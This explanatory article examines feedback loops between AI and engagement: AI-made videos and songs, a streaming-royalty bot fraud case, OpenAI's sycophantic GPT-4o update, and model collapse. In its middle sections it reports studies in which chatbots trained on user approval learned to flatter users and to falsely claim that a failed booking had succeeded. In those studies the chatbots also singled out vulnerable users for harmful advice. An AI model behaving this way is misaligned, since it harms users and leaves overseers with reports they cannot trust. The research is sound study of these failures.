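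The possible earnings are large. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, had 2.07 billion views from just over 500 videos. Many were variations on the same set-up, which is consistent with the copying strategy. Kapwing estimated the channel's income at $4.25 million a year, or about $2 for every thousand of those views. The estimate uses an average rate that the statistics site Social Blade applies to view counts, and Kapwing doesn't know whether the channel collects any advertising money. According to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*, the journalist Max Read finds that most producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Brazil, where YouTube can pay more than the median wage.

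### Do viewers want these videos?

People may watch these videos simply because they like them. Cuentos Facinantes, a Spanish-language channel with Dragon Ball stories, had 5.95 million subscribers when Kapwing counted, and subscribing is a more deliberate choice than letting the next video play. TikTok says many people enjoy AI-made material, from digital art to science explainers. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has compared generative AI to the synthesizer and argued that how much of a video is AI-made doesn't make it better or worse.

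Some makers also put work into their videos. Jonathan Laramy's *Chloe VS History* videos use a lifelike AI presenter to present history, though viewers have complained about historical errors. A ban on AI pictures would remove his videos along with carelessly made ones.

Views and subscriptions measure satisfaction only indirectly. Kapwing cites a BBC journalist who observed that comments attacking AI often get far more likes than the posts they appear under. But people who read comments may not be typical viewers, and toddlers can't give a considered opinion of what they watch.

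TikTok probably has better evidence of how much of this viewing people want. Since 2025, it has let people choose to see more or less AI-made material. If the company published how many people chose less, and whether they then spent less time on the app, outsiders would have a better idea too.

### Michael Smith's songs and bots

Platforms can also pay for attention when no one is watching or listening. Between 2017 and 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used bots (automated programs) to play songs he owned on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, and collected the royalties. The law firm Venable (2026) describes this kind of scheme as "automated content meeting automated attention".

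*United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a US Department of Justice indictment, explains that streaming services generally pay a percentage of their revenue into a pool, which is divided among rights holders in proportion to plays. If a $1 million pool covers 200 million plays, each play earns half a cent. If bots add 20 million plays, the rate falls to about 0.45 cents, and the real artists together lose about $91,000. The service pays out $1 million in both cases, so the direct loss falls on the artists.

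In October 2017, Smith emailed himself a calculation. He had 1,040 bot accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day, and expected half a cent per play. That came to $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Each account would bring in about $95 a month, far more than a subscription cost. Smith usually bought family plans, which were cheaper. From about 2020 to 2023, he put $1.3 million of his royalties into debit cards that paid for more accounts.

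The main obstacle was fraud detection. Hundreds of thousands of daily plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, so Smith wrote in 2018 that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". In February 2019, an AI music company agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of their streaming revenue. At the minimum payment, each song cost between 20 cents and $2. Excluding the cost of the accounts, 40 to 400 plays would recover that amount. If the bot plays from Smith's 2017 calculation were spread over 100,000 songs, each song would get fewer than seven a day.

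WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes the same change in streaming fraud generally. Fraudsters used to play a few songs millions of times each, but with AI they can upload millions of songs and play each one only a few thousand times.

Smith's income grew much more slowly than the return on each account would have allowed. He reported about $110,000 a month in June 2019. In February 2024 he claimed to have earned $12 million since 2019, an average of roughly $200,000 a month. Opening accounts took a lot of work, and services removed songs that got too many plays, so he could not reinvest all his earnings.

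Companies noticed the fraud early but did not stop it. A distributor, which delivers musicians' songs to streaming services, warned Smith about one song in March 2018 and in October said it would remove all his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in March 2019. Smith denied wrongdoing each time and kept releasing music through other distributors. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that pays American songwriters part of their royalties, halted his payments in March and April 2023.

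That April, Smith's bots played his songs 80.9 million times through YouTube Music family plans. Taylor Swift's songs had 9.3 million plays on the same plans, according to Your EDM's *US Musician Jailed for 18 Months Over $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud* (2026). Play counts for individual songs hid the fraud, but a total for each owner would have made it obvious. Spreading the losses across many artists probably also helped hide it, since an artist who loses a few dollars has little reason to investigate. Smith's lawyers called the harm to each artist negligible, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*

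Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. On 6 October 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He must also forfeit $8,091,843.64. The indictment had alleged more than $10 million in fraudulent royalties. Your EDM reports that prosecutors now estimate he earned over $14 million in total, of which more than $8 million was fraudulent.

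### AI songs on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer tries to weaken this loop with software, introduced in early 2025, that detects fully AI-generated songs. We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) reports that Deezer keeps these songs out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer also withholds payment for plays it considers fraudulent.

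Uploads kept growing anyway. Deezer counted about 10,000 AI songs a day in early 2025, roughly 10% of all uploads, and 75,000 a day in April 2026, roughly 44%. Those percentages imply that other uploads rose only from about 90,000 to 95,000 a day. AI songs have apparently added to other music without replacing it, though some of the rise in AI songs could come from better detection.

Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports that AI songs accounted for 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer in April 2026, and that Deezer judged about 85% of those plays fraudulent. Genuine plays of AI songs would then make up less than 0.5% of all plays. As in the cartoon example, cheap production has multiplied uploads without a similar increase in the audience.

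AI songs don't explain most of the fraud, either. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that Deezer classed 8% of all plays in 2025 as fraudulent. Even if AI songs had 3% of plays and 85% of those were fraudulent, they would account for only about a third of the fraudulent plays. The rest involved songs that Deezer had not identified as AI-made.

Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, claims in NE Herald's *44 pct of tracks on Deezer are AI-generated* that the company's measures have minimized AI-related fraud and the dilution of other artists' payments. The low share of plays that go to AI-generated tracks is consistent with this, but Deezer has no comparison group to show what would have happened without the measures.

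The measures also make it harder to tell whether people want AI music. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Deezer removed AI songs from playlists partly to see how many people would play them unprompted, and found that about 70% of the plays were fraudulent. Listeners can't easily seek out a song they have never heard, so the genuine audience may be small because of the removal as well as a lack of interest.

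Deezer's rules probably have little effect on supply because distributors can send the same song to several services. If another service pays, a producer loses almost nothing by also uploading to Deezer, even without earning anything there. Publishers likewise had little reason to adapt when Facebook switched a few thousand readers to a chronological feed. Producers would have little reason to make fewer songs unless larger services adopted similar rules.

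According to SlashGear, YouTube will not ban generative AI as long as channels say that they use it. A label may help viewers avoid such videos, but by itself it doesn't change how much a video earns per view, so the cartoon that cost $0.50 to make still breaks even at 500 views.

### Changing what a play pays

A streaming service could refuse to pay for songs with fewer than, say, 1,000 plays a year. This would cut off producers who upload thousands of songs and wait for a few listeners to find each one. The minimum would hardly have hindered Smith, because by his 2017 calculation his accounts could generate about 241 million plays a year, enough for 241,000 songs to reach it.

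Dividing the royalties differently would have hurt him more. Complete Music Update's *American man pleads guilty to multi-million dollar streaming fraud* explains that the fraud works because royalties can exceed the cost of the subscriptions until someone catches the fraudster. If a service instead divided each subscriber's fee among only the songs that subscriber played, and 70% of fees went to royalties, a bot account that cost $10 a month could return at most $7, however many songs it played.

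Every dollar spent on accounts would then return at most 70 cents. With a loop gain below one, the scheme would run out of money even if nobody detected it. Fraudsters could still hijack other people's accounts or use free ones that carry advertising. The change would not affect cheap AI videos with real viewers.

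## The GPT-4o update trained on users' approval

Views and plays influence which videos and songs people make. Users' reactions can change a chatbot's replies more directly, because the developer can use them to retrain the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

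### What OpenAI released and withdrew

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction therefore came about three days after the rollout began, and the full repair was complete after about five. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

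Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, known as sycophancy, as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval.

OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

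Before release, the update generally did well on offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

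OpenAI used users' approval twice, first as a training reward and then as a reason to release the update. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures. If a reward for thumbs-ups teaches a model to flatter, a test that counts thumbs-ups will record the flattery as an improvement. The only warning came from the testers, whose judgement didn't depend on what users liked.

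### How a reward for approval can teach flattery

Suppose the bicycle hobbyist asks a chatbot whether to quit a steady job and make videos full-time. The model drafts two replies. The candid one points out that the channel earns very little and suggests waiting a year. The flattering one calls the plan brilliant. In this invented example, the main reward signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A second signal, trained on past thumbs ratings, predicts that the hobbyist will prefer the flattery and scores the replies 0.5 and 0.9. The training program combines the two:

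total reward = (1 − approval weight) × main score + approval weight × approval score

| Approval weight | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply wins once the weight passes one third. Training then makes similar replies more likely for other users too.

The table also shows how changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. If the weight starts at 20% and two teams each propose adding ten percentage points, each team will test its own change at 30% and find that candid replies still score higher than flattering ones. Both changes together raise the weight to 40%, where flattering replies score higher. This would fit OpenAI's description, but the company has not published its weights, so outsiders cannot check whether it happened.

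Thumbs ratings, like watch time, measure a user's reaction long before any regret sets in. In its first explanation of the update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### A test on Meta's users

The clearest evidence from real users comes from Meta, whose chatbot lets people mark a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of this reward. The other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They compared the versions in an A/B test with about a million prompts for each.

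| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version clearly received more hearts. The increase for the moderate version is less certain and, given the margin of error, could be anywhere from less than 1% to almost 19%. Both versions also scored somewhat worse on safety.

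People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Training for hearts therefore encouraged goodbyes, although they were only a sign that a pleasant conversation was ending. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to someone typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

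Because only the reward weight differed, the experiment shows that rewarding approval changed the replies. OpenAI's accounts can't show this for GPT-4o. But the main change was a more cheerful tone, and Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot praised bad plans or agreed with false claims more often. They did find that the heart predictor sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, since people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing.

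It is harder to establish whether people return to a chatbot because it pleases them. On Meta's service, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. Their odds were 8% higher when that share was ten percentage points higher, and the figure for thumbs-ups was 5%. People who already like a chatbot probably both give more hearts and come back more, so this doesn't show that pleasing replies bring them back. The A/B test could have shown whether they do, but its reported results cover hearts and not return visits.

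### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Some people may give a thumbs-up to advice that harms them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study what a model learns from such ratings. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated conversations from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, retrained the chatbot on these examples, and repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

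This is a complete feedback loop, and harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking system failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot reported it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage whatever the user wanted to do. One reply praised a pharmacist's plan to take medicines from work and sell them to buy lottery tickets.

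At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy task with only some users open to manipulation. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice while treating the rest appropriately. When both kinds of user began with identical messages, the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later replies and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with the vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

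This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If one conversation in 50 contains dangerous advice, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of it. An expert who tests the chatbot without posing as a vulnerable person may never see it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem too. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original.

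The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. The chatbot's written reasoning did not give a clear warning either, because it nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user.

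These results depend heavily on the simulated users. The researchers instructed some of them to be gullible and to reward bad advice, and they made the booking system fail every time. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but it doesn't measure how often real people give them. For evidence involving real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead the people who check their answers to factual and coding questions.

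### Moloch's Bargain

Companies also have a reason to train models to please customers rather than the people chatting with the models. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models to write advertisements, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a text, 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. A second method also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments. The title refers to achieving competitive success by sacrificing honesty and safety.

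Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for problems such as false claims. These problems became more common in nine of ten comparisons, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. For example, one advertisement described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

The paper's best-known figures make the effect look clearer than it is. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. "Sales" means how often simulated customers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, with 50% as a tie, so a 6.3% increase means they preferred it 56.3% of the time. The method that gained 6.3 points in sales increased deception by 5.7%, while the one that increased deception by 14.0% gained 5.9 points. The election figures combine results from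 two different models.

The 14.0% rise is also small in absolute terms. Misleading advertisements went from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, or about three more among 1,024 products. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of those runs the original and trained models had identical rates. The change in social media posts was larger but inconsistent between the two models. False claims rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts for one model, which won 57.5% of its comparisons. For the other model, they fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular.

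El and Zou's results depended on how they described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading advertisements and populist rhetoric still increased, but false claims in campaign statements did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the trained model's advertisements, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). That makes the simulated preferences more believable for sales, but they judged only the text. A customer who receives a case made of a different material than advertised can complain, return it or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabrications. The experiment also doesn't test the "race to the bottom" they fear, because no competitor retrains in response to a rival's success.

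### Fifteen generations of a chatbot

OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year, but it restored the old version of GPT-4o within days. That left little time to collect ratings of the flattering model that could be used to train a successor. The incident therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a company repeatedly trains new models on users' ratings of earlier ones.

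*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a Meta model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight came after the public launch in July 2024, about one every five weeks. For each new generation, Meta used recent conversations to train reward models, which score replies, and then trained the chatbot to score well. The stated goal was engagement. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight post-launch models increased both how often people used the characters and how much they used them.

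Version 12 was the exception. A reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from Meta's internal testing. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. In the A/B test, frequency of use barely changed and depth of use fell by 2.9%. The team now limits how far one round of training can move the model by aiming for a preference rate of about 60% and treating anything above 65% as a warning.

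An A/B test could reveal the fault in version 12 because the fault lowered the metric that Meta wanted to raise, whereas the fault in OpenAI's update apparently raised the metrics. Nie and colleagues did not set out to measure whether users were better off.

Nie and colleagues were nevertheless cautious about training on users' reactions, which remained noisy even after filtering. They based the main reward on trained annotators' choices, and used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples. They consider using such signals in reinforcement learning an unsolved problem.

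### How much one incident can prove

Almost everything known about the training of the April update comes from OpenAI. The software developer Willison (2025) called the company's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. In the second account, OpenAI is unusually frank about its decision to release the update, and a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing mistake. The account gives much less information about causes. OpenAI did not publish the share of flattering replies before and after the update, or results from a version trained without the thumbs reward.

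In its longer account, OpenAI says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward flattery, to which several changes may have contributed. Others have given simpler explanations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, for example, reports that the company attributed the flattery to overtraining on thumbs ratings. Meta's experiment makes it more plausible that the thumbs reward contributed, since it isolated an approval reward and found an effect, but how much it contributed remains unknown.

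OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. If those rules had applied in April, the testers' doubts might have delayed the update. But the results of Williams and colleagues suggest that a general test for flattery can miss advice that harms only a few users. A company would also need to examine conversations like those it trained on, which outsiders generally can't see.

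Advertising could make it more expensive for companies to limit engagement, because a chatbot that shows advertisements can earn more the longer people stay, whereas subscribers pay the same fee however long they chat. El and Zou found that OpenAI's service for customising models rejected their election task, but reported no comparable limits on training models to sell products or attract engagement. Neither the simulations nor Meta's tests compare chatbots with different sources of income.

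### Would anyone have noticed a smaller shift?

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Users noticed because the change was large and reached everyone within two days. A smaller change might have looked just as good in the A/B tests, raised fewer doubts among testers and drawn no public complaints.

Meta's moderate version shows how a smaller shift can escape attention. When Han and colleagues read its replies, they saw none of the repetitive goodbyes that gave away the aggressive version. The share of replies containing "bye" had nearly tripled, but they found this by counting only because they already knew which word to count.

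Small shifts could also accumulate. If 10% of a chatbot's replies are flattering and each update adds two percentage points, the share doubles to 20% after five updates. Each A/B test against the previous version would show a difference of only two points, and users might rate every update as an improvement. People would have no sudden change to complain about. It is unclear whether earlier GPT-4o updates drifted in this way, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy with which to compare them.

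A developer could detect such drift by giving each new version the same set of prompts and comparing its replies with those of a version from a year earlier. The prompts should include messages from users who have bad plans, hold false beliefs or seem easy to influence. People who don't know which version wrote which reply could then judge whether the chatbot had agreed when it should have objected. Outsiders could run the same comparison only if the company kept its old versions available.

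## AI-written web pages as training data

Some chatbot replies end up on the web. Suppose the bicycle hobbyist asks a chatbot how to remove rust from a chain and publishes the reply as a web page. A search engine ranks the page, another chatbot reads it while answering a stranger's question, and the stranger publishes that answer too. Later, a developer collects both pages to train a new model. The loop through search can complete within days, because a chatbot can read a page as soon as a search engine lists it, but the loop through training can't complete until the next model is trained.

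### How much of the web is AI-written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) examined 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies part of the public web about once a month. Developers train many language models on filtered text from it. The sample contained 10,000 pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the researchers treated a score of 0.2 or more as a sign that AI had written or substantially edited the page.

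In July 2026, 10% of pages reached that score. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, most of them presumably false alarms. It agreed with the same company's commercial detector on 96% of pages, but two detectors that rarely flag anything would agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. Pew doesn't report how many AI-written pages the detector missed.

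Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages. They tried to correct for both kinds of detector error by estimating error rates from texts of known origin and from pages older than ChatGPT. By their estimate, 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

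Missed pages alone are unlikely to explain the gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% for English, because Open Pangram would have to miss about 70% of AI-written pages. Visokay and colleagues also counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes pages such as login screens, while Pew mentions no such minimum. The higher figure probably better reflects training data, since developers also discard pages with little prose.

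AI text is least common where developers are most likely to look for good writing. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages from the most linked sites, compared with 27.5% from the least linked, and on about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Wikipedia also has some. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, found that detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of older articles flagged more than 5% of new English articles.

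The effect of AI text on the web's content is less clear. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) linked the rise in AI text to pages that were more alike in meaning and more cheerful. They found no statistically significant evidence that pages became less accurate or less varied in style. The study used 33 monthly samples ending in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Other changes to the web in those months could have contributed to the increases in similarity and cheerfulness, and the study could have missed a small loss of accuracy.

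### From search results to AI answers

Search engines already send people to AI-written pages. In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) classified sites that Bing returned for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025 and judged 13.6% of those sites mostly machine-written.

Ranking can further raise the share of AI-written pages. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then added AI-written articles one at a time. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they took about 80% of the top ten places, whether a keyword formula or a language model did the ranking, but the share of correct answers based on those results stayed at about 68% to 70%.

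Part of the reason is that the AI articles were good. A language model rated 67% of them factually correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. But each article blended the same ten pages, so twenty of them could fill the results without adding any new evidence, and a test of accuracy would not reveal this. When Yu and colleagues used deliberately false articles instead, the language model kept almost all of them out of the top ten. The keyword formula gave them 19% of the places, though the final answers seldom cited them.

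In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated a model answering questions from web pages that increasingly included its own articles. The model started with real web pages. In each round, it answered a question ten times, then expanded one of its answers into an article, which joined the pages available for the next round. For questions about the best products, places or people, they called the answers collapsed when all ten named exactly the same ones. In their largest test, with 742 questions and a search tool that chose the sources, the share of questions with collapsed answers rose from 7% to 74% within 30 rounds. The answers did not collapse when the model's articles were left out.

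One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first, half the answers mentioned a streamer called xQc. After five rounds, all of them did, and none mentioned Ninja, who had also been a frequent choice. Nine runs of the same question each settled on a list, but the lists differed, which counts as instability under the definitions above.

Collapse happens more easily in the simulation than it would on the real web, because one model writes every added article and nobody else publishes anything new. Druck and Smith, who work for the company Graphite Growth, also ran a detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited when answering their questions. It classed 38.9% as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. This suggests that ChatGPT already draws on AI-written pages, as the loop requires, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's answers have become more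 alike.

### One source that looks like several

AI rewriting can also lead to circular sourcing, where a single claim looks well supported because several pages repeat it. Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* gives the example of a gadget review. An AI system summarises the review, a second site turns it into a buying guide and a third site rewrites it. A chatbot then finds several pages that agree, although only one person tested the gadget.

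Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether this misleads language models. They showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
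| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, responded to copies much as they did to confirmations, regardless of the label. The increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report. More copies did not always raise acceptance. With ten, it fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. The people didn't exist, so the models had no other information about them. When the false claims contradicted facts that models usually get right, three copies raised phi4's acceptance only from 7% to 24%.

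Other work suggests that language models handle exact copies better than paraphrases. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models discount exact repetition. But *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that paraphrases of one argument can outweigh support from distinct documents. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports used different wording. With a note that the reports were rewrites of one story, it still accepted 36%.

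The usual software for finding duplicates also misses reworded copies. The version that Metales and colleagues tested linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. They had more success checking whether a later report named people, places or organisations missing from the earlier one, as independent reporting usually does. This separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but caught only 17% of the derivative articles that occur naturally in the news. Simply telling a model to discount copies can also make it discount evidence that is not a copy, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026).

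These experiments put the reports in the model's prompt. Repetition also matters in training. Metales and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Churina and colleagues in which a model's answers changed sharply as false claims made up a larger share of its additional training text.

### Model collapse in a bell curve

The best-known concern about training on AI-written text is that models lose variety, even when nobody publishes anything false. Shumailov and colleagues raised it in their 2024 paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They repeatedly retrained a small language model, OPT-125m, each time on text written by its previous version. The output became less varied and eventually stopped resembling the original text.

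The same effect is simple enough to calculate for a bell curve. Suppose we draw 100 points from a bell curve and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those points most probable. We then draw 100 new points from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away and repeat.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own mean. That mean lies in the middle of these particular points, so the distances come out slightly too small. With 100 points, the shortfall averages 1%:

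expected variance after t rounds = 0.99^t × original variance

On average, about 90% of the variance is left after ten rounds and 37% after 100. A few runs stay wide and pull that average up, so the median run keeps only about 13% after 100 rounds. Dividing by 99 instead of 100, the standard correction, keeps the average constant, but the median run still shrinks to about 36%.

The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation after 100 rounds. Separate runs therefore produce narrow curves with different centres, much like the lists of streamers.

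Rare values disappear first. At the start, about one point in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre. If the variance falls to 37% and the centre stays put, only one in 1.4 million lies that far from the centre. Druck and Smith give a simpler example, a die that never shows a 2 in ten rolls. A model fitted to those rolls gives 2 a probability of zero, and training on its own output can't bring the 2 back. The equivalent in a language model is an unusual word or an obscure fact. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage in which rare patterns fade while average performance looks stable, so a developer who watches only average scores may notice the loss late.

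Larger samples slow this down. With a million points, the expected loss is one millionth per round. But sampling is only one of three sources of error that *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites from Shumailov and colleagues. The other two are the limited range of patterns a model can represent and errors in how training fits those patterns. More data doesn't necessarily remove either.

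### How much real data is enough

Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment kept none of the original data after the first round. When they kept 10% of it, the model degraded only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers have no reason to throw old data away. They showed for a simple statistical model that the error stays below a fixed limit if each round adds synthetic data to a pool that still contains the original data, even if the original data's share of the pool shrinks towards zero.

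These rules give very different results for the bell curve.

| Points used for each fit | Real share | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the latest curve | 0% after the first round | 37% after 100 rounds, then towards zero |
| 99 from the latest curve, 1 new real point | 1% | Settles at 66% |
| 90 from the latest curve, 10 new real points | 10% | Settles at 95% |
| All points so far, real and synthetic | 1% by round 100, and falling | Never below 98% |

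Pooling works so well here because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, so its sampling error matters less and less.

Hardt studies a different source of error, a starting model that is wrong, and asks how quickly fresh real data corrects it. He assumes unlimited data, which removes sampling error, so a model trained only on its own output would stay the same. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by the synthetic share of the new training data. Removing 90% of the error takes 22 rounds with 10% real data and 230 rounds with 1%.

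Hardt proves that the share of real data can shrink, but not too fast. If it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum of the shares grows without limit and the error disappears. If it runs 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and half of the initial error remains forever.

Pooling is a disadvantage in Hardt's setting because the pool also preserves the output of bad early models. If half the data added each round is real, the error eventually falls so slowly that cutting it by 90% takes 100 times as many rounds as have already passed. If only a tenth of the added data is real, it takes ten billion times as many. Keeping everything is therefore a good policy for a developer who starts with good data, but not for one who starts with a flawed model's output.

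Both results suggest that a web about three-quarters human-written is far from collapse. But that average could be misleading, because Hardt's result holds only if there is real data on every subject. If one chatbot wrote every page about a rare bicycle part, millions of human-written pages about cooking would not correct its mistakes.

### Has any deployed model degraded?

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) states that model collapse has been observed in practice, but it cites as evidence two 2024 papers, one by Shumailov and colleagues, that both report experiments in which researchers set up the feedback loop themselves. No published measurement appears to trace a decline in a deployed model to AI-written pages in its training data. The field also lacks an agreed definition of collapse, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* points out,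 so two researchers could disagree about whether the same model had collapsed.

The absence of such a case is only mildly reassuring, because developers test new models before release and would probably hold back one that was plainly worse than its predecessor. Better training methods could also raise a model's average scores and so hide a decline in its knowledge of obscure subjects.

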